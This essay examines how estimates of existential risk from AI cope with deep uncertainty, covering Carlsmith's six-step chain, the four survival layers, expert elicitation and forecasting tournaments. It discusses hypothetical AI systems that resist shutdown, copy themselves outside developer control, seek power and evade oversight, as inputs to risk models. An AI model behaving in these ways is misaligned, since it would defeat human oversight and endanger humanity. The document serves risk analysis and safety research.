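# How estimates of AI risk handle deep uncertainty: single distributions, ranges and tails

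## What makes uncertainty about AI risk deep

An estimate of AI risk is a judgement, usually put as a number, about how likely harm from artificial intelligence is, when it may come and how large it may be. Researchers, forecasters, AI companies and governments all make such estimates. The harms range from a fault in one company's software to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Analysts can often count past cases of the smaller harms, but there are no past existential catastrophes to count, so an estimate for one has to come from a model and from expert judgement. Experts dispute both the numbers and the models, a condition that policy analysts call deep uncertainty.

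### The parts of an estimate

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, start from the 1983 definition of risk by Britain's Royal Society as the probability that a particular adverse event occurs during a stated period, or results from a particular challenge. They point out that the European Union's AI Act combines the probability of a harm with its severity. So an estimate can be about whether something happens, when it happens, or how much harm it does. Whether it happens is a yes-or-no question answered with a probability, while the date and the amount of harm are quantities that can take many values. Much of the argument over how to report AI risk depends on that difference.

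An analyst needs a model, however crude, to put a number on AI risk. A simple model might have two steps, with figures invented here for illustration: a 50% probability that by 2040 some company builds an AI system able to resist being switched off, and a 20% probability that such a system, if built, escapes human control for good. Multiplying them gives a 10% probability that both happen. The 50% and the 20% are the model's parameters, or numerical inputs. The decision to use those two steps and multiply their probabilities is its structure.

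A critic could accept both parameters and still reject the 10%, because the model leaves out catastrophes in which no single system escapes. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describe routes of roughly this kind, where rare and very large harms arise from interactions between AI systems and economic incentives, corporate governance and infrastructure. A better value for the 20% would not add such routes to the model.

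Analysts can also break down the same risk in different ways. Zanotti and colleagues borrow a framework from disaster planning that splits risk into hazard (the source of harm), exposure (the people and things it could reach) and vulnerability (how easily it hurts them). Under this framework, the risk from an AI system that manages road traffic comes mainly from hazard. The risk from a recommender system on a platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU comes from exposure, and the risk from a robot that looks after elderly people comes from their vulnerability.

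### Randomness and ignorance

A probability can reflect randomness or ignorance, which risk analysts call aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Randomness is chance in the world, and evidence does not reduce it. Studying a fair die more closely does not help anyone predict how it will land. Ignorance is lack of knowledge about something that may already be settled, and evidence can reduce it. When a tossed coin has landed but is covered by a hand, the odds are still even for anyone who has not looked.

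A 10% estimate of AI catastrophe could reflect chance events or uncertainty about which theory is correct. Suppose one analyst thinks the outcome depends on accidents, such as whether an operator notices a warning in time, and that catastrophe would follow in one out of ten possible histories. A second analyst thinks the way AI systems learn already determines the outcome, and gives 10% credence to a theory on which catastrophe is certain. Both report 10%, but research that confirmed or refuted the theory would move the second analyst's estimate to 100% or 0%, while the first analyst has no reason to expect such a jump.

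### Knight, Ellsberg and the definition of deep uncertainty

Most later writing on deep uncertainty starts from a distinction in Knight's (1921) *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, which kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Knight's test was whether anyone can form a group of similar cases. An insurer can group ten thousand houses, learn from past fires how many burn in a year, and turn each owner's uncertain loss into a nearly fixed cost. When a situation is "in a high degree unique", there is no such group from which to estimate a frequency. The first loss of control over a very capable AI system would be an extreme example of such a situation.

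*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a way to test whether Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty affects what people do. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If someone draws one ball, the probability that it is red is 1/3. The probability that it is black could be anything from 0, if all 60 are yellow, to 2/3, if all 60 are black.

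Ellsberg offered people two choices, each with $100 at stake. Would they rather bet on red or on black? And would they rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"? A very frequent pattern was to take red in the one choice and "black or yellow" in the other, which are the two bets with known odds (1/3 and 2/3). No single set of probabilities fits those answers. Preferring red to black implies

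$$P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black}).$$

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies

$$P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}),$$

and once yellow drops out of both sides, black has to be more probable than red.

This was thin evidence about people in general, because the bets were hypothetical, the respondents were largely fellow theorists, and no counts were reported. But those theorists were hard to dismiss as confused. Some, including the economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, gave consistent answers. Others saw the inconsistency, thought it over and kept their preferences, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice the pattern violates. Ellsberg's explanation was that people consider not only the payoffs and their likelihoods but also how much information they have, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree. He called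 poor information in this sense ambiguity, and expected to find it in the results of research and development, among other places.

The urn is still a tidy problem. Everyone agrees that it holds ninety balls of three colours and that one ball will come out. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the RAND Corporation of how to plan decades ahead, dropped even that much agreement. On their definition uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

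1. the right models of how the main forces in the situation relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Because the definition includes the words "cannot agree", uncertainty can be deep even when every expert is confident, if their models conflict. The definition also goes beyond Knight by including values. Two officials could share every probability about AI and still disagree about how much present benefit to give up for a small reduction in the chance of extinction.

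RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current summary of the field, keeps the same three parts and contrasts them with "predict-then-act", which means settling on a forecast and then choosing the best policy for it. The objection is that a policy tuned to one forecast may do badly if the forecast is wrong.

### Where AI fits the definition

Not all uncertainty about AI risk is deep. Zanotti and colleagues allow that an ordinary risk assessment might work for a system built on explicit symbolic rules and used in a controlled setting. Their difficulty is with general-purpose systems such as large language models, which people keep using for tasks the systems weren't trained to do. Anyone can foresee that someone will trick such a system into writing malicious software, but Zanotti and colleagues can't see how to assign a probability to that before large numbers of people are using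 the system. Taken literally, this is too strong, since anyone can write down 30%. The difficulty is giving a reason for 30% that wouldn't support 5% or 70% equally well.

Kolt and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty to how AI develops. As developers add computing power and data, one broad measure of a model's training error falls along a fairly smooth curve, but the model's specific capabilities are much harder to predict and can seem to appear suddenly. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao predicted would resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems when OpenAI's o3 solved over 25%. A well-qualified expert was therefore wrong by a wide margin on a question far narrower than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. One failed forecast does not prove that capabilities are unpredictable,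 however, and the smooth curve is some evidence that they can be predicted.

They also point to feedback between AI models. The output of AI models enters the training data of later models, so errors can compound, and AI models increasingly help test the safety of other AI models. Many products rely on the same few underlying models, so they may fail together, whereas Knight's insurer relies on houses not all burning down at once.

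### Five forms of answer

An analyst who has to answer under these conditions can give the answer in several forms. The examples below use the question "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?", and all their figures are invented.

| Form | An answer in that form | What the analyst is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 10% | One number, with no spread |
| Distribution over a date | 4% by 2040, 7% by 2060, 10% by 2100 | A probability for every span of years |
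| Distribution over a probability | 60% weight on a probability of 1%, 30% weight on 10%, 10% weight on 64% | A weight for each candidate probability, and so an average |
| Probability range | Between 1% and 64% | The two limits and nothing about the values between them |
| Scenario | An AI system copies itself outside its developer's control and nobody can shut it down | That this could happen |

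A distribution over a loss, in deaths or dollars, works like the one over a date. Zanotti and colleagues think a point estimate can be good enough when the uncertainty is slight, as with a fair die. The tools they list for harder cases include intervals, probabilities of probabilities, and belief functions, which represent the evidence for and against a claim separately.

A distribution over a probability is easy to confuse with a probability range, because a summary may print both as "1% to 64%". The distribution also gives weights to the probabilities between those limits, so it implies an average even if nobody reports it. Somebody who gives only the limits has declined to settle on an average, as a person might for the chance of drawing black from Ellsberg's urn.

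### Percentiles and tails

Analysts usually describe a distribution by its percentiles. The true value has a 10% chance of being below the 10th percentile, a 50% chance of being below the 50th (the median), and a 90% chance of being below the 90th. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so the true value should fall outside it one time in five.

Kolt and colleagues mention an AI system that runs a wastewater plant, malfunctions and discharges untreated waste. Suppose an analyst estimates the cost at a median of $100 million, with an 80% interval of $60 million to $140 million (again, invented figures). If the distribution is normal, or bell-shaped, a cost above $300 million has less than one chance in ten billion. Another distribution could have the same median and 80% interval but a 1% chance of a cost above $300 million, perhaps because the plant also supplies other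 infrastructure and the failure spreads. That distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme costs are far more probable than under a normal curve. If the costs in that 1% of cases average $10 billion, they add $100 million to the mean, about as much as all the other possibilities combined. A reader who sees only the interval cannot tell the two distributions apart.

### One bet, one event: only the mean counts

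Go back to the analyst with weights on 1%, 10% and 64%. What is the probability that the event happens? If candidate probability $p_i$ has weight $w_i$, the chance that this candidate is right and the event also happens is $w_i p_i$. Adding over the candidates gives

$$P(\text{event}) = \sum_i w_i p_i = 0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.64 = 0.10.$$

That sum is the mean of the distribution, $\bar p$. Now offer the analyst a bet that pays $W$ if the event happens and costs $L$ if it does not. Its expected value, the average result weighted by probability, is

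$$\sum_i w_i\,[\,p_i W - (1-p_i)L\,] = \bar p\,W - (1-\bar p)\,L.$$

The expected payoff depends only on the mean probability, $\bar p$, and not on the individual candidates. A bet that wins $90 or loses $10 is therefore exactly fair, as it would be for someone who was sure that the probability was 10%. The mean is still all that matters if the person is risk-averse, because replacing the dollar amounts with the person's utilities still leaves only two outcomes. The median of this distribution is 1%, so an analyst who reported the median as the probability of the event would be too low by a factor of ten.

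Knight had reached much the same conclusion without the algebra. He wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes "no difference for conduct". He thought hardly any decision is isolated in this way, except one that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Existential catastrophe looks like that exception on the largest scale, which is a point in favour of using a single number.

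Ellsberg's respondents are the trouble for this view. Spread the weights evenly over the possible numbers of black balls and the mean probability of black is 1/3, the same as red, so a person who reasons by the mean should not care which colour to bet on. Many did care. There is a good reply on behalf of the mean, and Ellsberg himself noted the device it needs: let the bettor toss a coin to choose the colour. Heads means black and tails means yellow. If the probability of black is $\lambda$, the chance of winning is

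$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}-\lambda\right) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

whatever the urn holds. The ambiguity has gone. But the trick needs a bettor who is free to take either side, and a government deciding whether to allow the release of one AI model has no coin that would cancel its ignorance in this way.

Ellsberg's own defence was that confidence in an estimate is a separate judgement from the estimate. The estimate should already reflect any evidence about which colour is likelier. A person can then still consider how far to trust it, and let that affect the choice.

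Anyone who accepts the weights must also accept the mean, but with AI there is reason to doubt the weights. Halving the weight on 64% and giving the difference to 1% lowers the answer from 10% to just under 7%. Doubling it at the expense of 1% raises the answer to about 16%. The argument for reporting a range starts from the possibility that no evidence can settle which weighting is right, which would make 10% one of several defensible answers.

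Even when people agree on the weights, the result applies only to one bet on one yes-or-no event, and people often want AI risk estimates for other purposes. The spread matters when the unknown is a quantity, such as a date or a death toll, or when the same uncertain probability enters a calculation several times, through repeated trials or linked steps. It also matters when someone can learn more before acting, although Kolt and colleagues warn that it may be too late to intervene by the time people properly understand an AI system's effects. Finally, it matters when a company must show a given level of confidence. For example, a company can't show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1% by reporting a mean.

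## Choosing the steps of the estimate

The choice of steps can matter more than the probabilities assigned to them. Suppose five safeguards stand between AI and catastrophe, and each has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others. If one working safeguard is enough to prevent catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is the probability that all five fail, which is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five must work, it is the probability that at least one fails, which is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000, even though both give each safeguard the same chance of working.

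### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) became the standard example of a chain, in which every step has to come true for catastrophe to follow. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk. He asked how likely it was that what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. These are AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, persuasion or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would involve.

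| Step, given all the steps above it | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
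| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. That is what makes it legitimate to multiply them, since for any two events

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A),$$

where the bar means "given". The 65% for a trillion dollars of damage is therefore not Carlsmith's probability that such damage occurs. His numbers put that at about 14% by this route.

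His estimates for the middle steps relied heavily on judgement. He chose only 40% for the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system's goals to fit what people want), partly because a dangerous system also has to look attractive to deploy. He expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, and he thought a system would need a fairly specific set of incentives to deceive its testers. On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less serious than losing control of the world.

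Carlsmith called the result unstable. Using low and high values for the steps, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to above 10%, without saying in the note which steps had changed. Setting the probability that APS systems would arrive to 100% would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he must also have raised other steps or his allowance for catastrophes outside the chain. The table records one person's judgment in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and is not a current estimate.

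Open Philanthropy asked people to review the report, and twelve reviewers' answers are public. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with the middle two at 2% and 3.5%. Most of that spread comes from the probabilities they gave to individual steps. David Thorstad, a philosopher and the reviewer with the lowest overall estimate, gave the alignment step 0.1%, where Carlsmith gave it 40%, and gave the disempowerment step 0.5%.

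But some of the spread comes from how the estimates are structured. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the second-highest total, gave six answers that multiply to 44%, yet his overall estimate was 65%. Either he put the other 21 percentage points on catastrophes that the six steps don't cover, or he did not trust the multiplication. Nate Soares, who had the highest total, used three steps instead of six: 85% that APS systems arrive, 95% that alignment is hard, and 95% that catastrophe follows.

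### Does a long chain push the answer down?

Kokotajlo and Soares worried about what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, the charge that someone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Carlsmith took the charge seriously and described several ways it could apply to him.

People are reluctant to give very high probabilities. An analyst who never goes above 90% will get at most 35% from a chain of ten steps and at most 12% from a chain of twenty. Splitting a step in two should not change the overall estimate. If the right probability for a step is 90%, each half should get about 95%, but an analyst who gives each half 90% lowers the step's probability to 81% without any new evidence about AI.

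It is also hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true. Here is an invented case. Society is either careful or careless about AI, with even odds, and catastrophe takes three failures. Each failure has a probability of 10% in a careful society and 90% in a careless one. Looked at alone, each failure has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

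$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 36.5\%.$$

The error is to forget that one failure is evidence of a careless society, which makes the next failure more likely. When each step is conditioned on the failures before it, the three probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to 36.5%.

This matters most at Carlsmith's disempowerment step. By then the world has ignored or mishandled any warnings it had, and AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith agreed that things would look dire but gave the step a probability of 40%, while Kokotajlo gave it 95%. Using Kokotajlo's figure and leaving Carlsmith's other steps unchanged raises the total from 5% to 12%.

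Catastrophe can also happen when one of the steps is false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepted this and would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for it. He left out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to seize control.

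His reply to the general charge was that short arguments have the opposite fault. A person asked directly for the probability of AI catastrophe may picture a vivid story and not notice how many separate things must happen for it to come true. Some events do require many things to happen. Showing that multiplication can be biased also does not show that a direct guess is better. I don't see how an analyst could use the fallacy to choose the number of steps, but it is a reason to distrust the later numbers in a chain until the analyst has explained how the earlier steps affected them.

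Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report clear and well reasoned, but he had a deeper objection than the number of steps. He thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. He expected governments and companies to respond so badly that humanity could fail even if alignment was fairly easy. If survival requires five safeguards to all work, an 80% chance for each still leaves catastrophe more likely than not. His objection depends on whether one good response, such as a timely ban, could make up for failures elsewhere.

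### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also start from survival, but in their model one success is enough. They describe four layers of safety:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
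4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. Writing T, C, A and O for the success of each layer and ¬ for "not", the probability of destruction is

$$P(\neg T)\times P(\neg C \mid \neg T)\times P(\neg A \mid \neg T,\neg C)\times P(\neg O \mid \neg T,\neg C,\neg A).$$

They then try out the opinions of several imaginary people. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a layer works if the layers to its left have failed.

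| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The rows illustrate the method and are not based on evidence. Cappelen and colleagues still conclude from them that the risk is at least about 5%. They argue that someone might give the two plateaus together as much as an 80% chance of saving humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so to keep the total below 5%, this person must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify so much confidence, because each layer has a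 serious problem. A ban, for example, requires the whole world to give up a technology that every country has a reason to want.

The length of time matters a lot here. Carlsmith's chain ended in 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years, and they argue against oversight partly on the ground that small risks add up. For example, an invented risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 5% over 50 years and 63% over 1,000 years. So an optimist about this century could still accept nearly everything they say about oversight.

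Asking how humanity could survive, rather than how catastrophe could happen, does not by itself change the estimate. In an appendix, Carlsmith rewrote his six steps as six ways for things to turn out fine and got the same total. But the choice of question determines which way an omission skews the estimate. Carlsmith's total is too low if he has overlooked a route to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues' total is too high if they have overlooked a route to survival.

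### What indifference implies

The moderate optimist's 50% for every layer is also the natural starting point for someone who has no idea how likely each layer is. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, Grossi (2025) accepts that starting point for the sake of argument and shows that it does not necessarily lead to 6.25%.

His first objection is that the layers overlap. People would probably use AI to watch over very powerful AI, and that only works if the AI doing the watching is itself aligned. Suppose half of the promising methods of oversight are of this kind. Once alignment has failed, Grossi argues, they are useless, so oversight's chance falls from 50% to 25% and the probability of destruction rises to

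$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.75 = 9.4\%.$$

He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. A ban on research is a crude method of oversight, and it has also failed by this stage. If a third of the methods depend on aligned AI, a third amount to a ban and a third depend on neither, the chance that oversight succeeds falls to one in six and the total becomes 10.4%.

The 25% depends on how the possibilities are divided up. Cappelen and colleagues define oversight so that it can only happen when alignment has failed. If the methods that don't need aligned AI have a 25% chance overall, and all of that falls in the half of cases where alignment fails, then their chance within that half is 50% again. Grossi's ignorant observer can therefore get either answer. This supports his wider case against reading much into such numbers, but it undermines his claim that the risk must be higher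 than 6.25%.

The wider argument concerns layers missing from the list. An obvious repair is to add a fifth layer called "some other way of surviving". Giving it a 50% chance halves the total to 3.1%. But if that layer turns out to consist of four separate ways, each with a 50% chance, there are eight layers and the total is 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a number or even a range, and that any estimate depends on an assumption about the unknown layer. He calls not knowing what the possibilities are "state-space uncertainty". His historical example is the steam engine, which engineers first developed to pump water out of mines.

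He also doubts that each layer leads cleanly to either survival or the next layer, a doubt he calls option uncertainty. For example, an accident might frighten governments into banning advanced AI, research funding might disappear, and someone might build a very powerful system anyway. The failed ban would leave people with out-of-date methods of control, so oversight would be less likely to work than if nobody had tried a ban. The four-layer model does not include this effect.

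I think Grossi is right that a catch-all layer has no natural probability, but wrong to treat this as a reason to stop estimating. An estimate of "about 6%, unless something saves us that nobody has thought of" is useful, provided that the reader sees the qualification as well as the number.

### Letting alignment and catastrophe race

Neither structure models the timing of individual events. Carlsmith's chain has a deadline, but none of its steps covers whether researchers solve alignment before or after a dangerous system arrives. A modeller with a background in health economics added the order of these two events to a version of the chain, using answers from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk.

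In the survey, the median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median date for solving alignment was 2060, so a model that used only the medians would have alignment solved a few years too late. But about a fifth of the answers put alignment clearly before catastrophe. The new model therefore drew dates at random from the survey thousands of times and recorded which event came first. It also allowed other disasters, such as a pandemic or a totalitarian world government, to happen before AI could cause a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. To get the same effect by changing a parameter, Carlsmith would have had to lower his 65% probability that APS systems would arrive to about 44%.

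Part of the fall came from probability moving to the other disasters, which does not make humanity more likely to survive. The estimate may also count the chance of solving alignment in time twice. When Carlsmith chose 40% for the alignment step, he mentioned that 50 years is a long time to make progress, so his number already allowed somewhat for a solution arriving in time. If the survey respondents reasoned the same way, taking the race into account again makes the answer too low. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, which its maker admitted was probably unrealistic.

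The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project aimed for a far more detailed structure. Its researchers tried to connect the main disagreements about AI risk in one map, so that a view about how suddenly AI improves, for example, would affect the estimated chance of losing control. In 2022 they published a description of the map and an early software version that could accept probabilities. They did not produce an overall estimate, and the project seems to have stopped by 2023. Such a map makes hidden assumptions easier to find, but someone has to supply a number for every connection, and most of those numbers would have no better basis than Carlsmith's six.

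### Checking someone's steps

A reader can begin by asking what each number assumes. In a good example of conditional reasoning, Carlsmith lowered the alignment step from 40% to 35% when he dropped the step about incentives from a shorter version of his argument, because he was no longer assuming strong incentives. Giving a late step the same probability whether or not the earlier ones happened is justified only if the steps are independent, which they seldom are in AI risk.

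A list of steps can also leave out routes to survival. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to the survival stories, the philosopher Dung describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to human goals, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as a form of oversight. Dung answers that this helps only if they had this future in mind when they chose the probability for oversight. He also rejects a catch-all layer, because nobody can estimate the chance of a group of stories without some idea of what is in it.

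Dung proposes using both structures. A list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound on the risk because it will miss some, and a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound for the same reason. These bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right, which is a demanding condition, but the comparison is still worth making.

Totals from estimates with different steps are comparable only if they cover the same risk. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but it covers thousands of years and includes terrorists misusing AI, which Carlsmith left out. It also excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power and leave people free in their private lives, which Carlsmith would probably count as disempowerment. Carlsmith's comparison of two versions of his own estimate is better matched. The shorter version has three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and comes to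 4.6%, against 5.1% for the six-step version. The agreement is still weak evidence, because he had got used to thinking in six steps before he tried three. The three-step version also covers everything in the longer one and more, so its total should not be lower, although Carlsmith would call a difference of half a point noise.

A disagreement between the two methods can be more informative. If one person's list of ways to be destroyed puts the risk at 12% and their list of ways to survive puts it at 6%, for the same event and date, at least one of the probabilities is wrong, because the first figure is a lower bound and the second is an upper bound.

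## Asking experts and combining their answers

Carlsmith and his reviewers reached very different estimates of the total risk, and no experiment can show whose was closest. Analysts who need a number, for one step or for the whole risk, therefore usually ask several people and combine their answers. The result depends on whom they ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers.

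### The IDEA protocol

When people discuss a number as a group, they often drift towards the view of whoever is most senior or speaks first. Structured elicitation methods are meant to prevent this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a variant of the older Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds.

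Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss their evidence and check that they have all read the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first and doesn't have to match anyone else's. The facilitator combines the second estimates, usually by a simple average.

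When the unknown is a quantity, each estimate consists of four answers:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and your highest?

The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to set limits too close to it. The fourth answer lets the analyst put everyone's interval on the same scale. Suppose (with invented figures) that an expert has to say how many companies in one country will suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack next year, and answers 20, 200, 60 and 70%. To turn this into an 80% interval, the analyst stretches each side by 80/70:

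$$60-(60-20)\times\tfrac{80}{70}\approx 14, \qquad 60+(200-60)\times\tfrac{80}{70}=220.$$

The stretching is only a convention, since the expert might have widened the interval differently. The protocol omits the fourth question for the probability of a single event, because the event will either happen or not, and nobody will ever observe a true probability to check against the interval.

Murray and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI ask experts to estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each tactic works and the damage from a successful attack, rather than the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. A security specialist knows something about each of these quantities. It is much less clear what expertise would help someone estimate the probability that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

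Few people know both AI and the field in which it might do harm, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as extra experts, after checking the models' answers against those of humans. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put a survey question about human extinction to 241 models from 33 developers. It warns that the answers are not independent judgements, because the models probably repeat what was in their training data, including published surveys of experts. Asking another hundred models would therefore add very little. Human experts who have all read the same few essays have the same problem to a lesser degree.

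### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a much larger exercise, in which 169 people spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were experts in relevant fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute took them through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and rewarded both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

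The median superforecaster gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion did not materially change either side's view. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

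The pattern in the forecasts also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2045 has no reason to make extreme forecasts about 2024. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain this way.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts, including four about AI progress. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

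| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about technology does not explain their AI forecasts. But the four AI results are close to a single surprise, because better language models raised all the scores together. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, while treating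 the results as a single event would favour them by only about 2.5 to 1.

Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Those rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. The results therefore give little information about who would foresee a sharp break such as an AI catastrophe. Accuracy on the short-run questions was also almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of long-run risk, so an analyst cannot use it to choose between the 0.38% and the 3%.

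Superforecasters may have changed their expectations since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a 2026 panel in which the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

### Eight more weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides in the tournament had argued for too short a time or with the wrong opponents. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned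 participants.

The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, debating online and by video, and revising their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation, by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds.

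Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Disagreement about whether very capable AI is coming does not seem to explain it either, because both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. In the collaboration, a group made up mainly of superforecasters already expected powerful AI and still put the probability of the catastrophe near 0.1%. This weakens the argument, based on the tournament results, that superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe are too low because they missed recent AI progress.

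The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet the participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

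The two groups still had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

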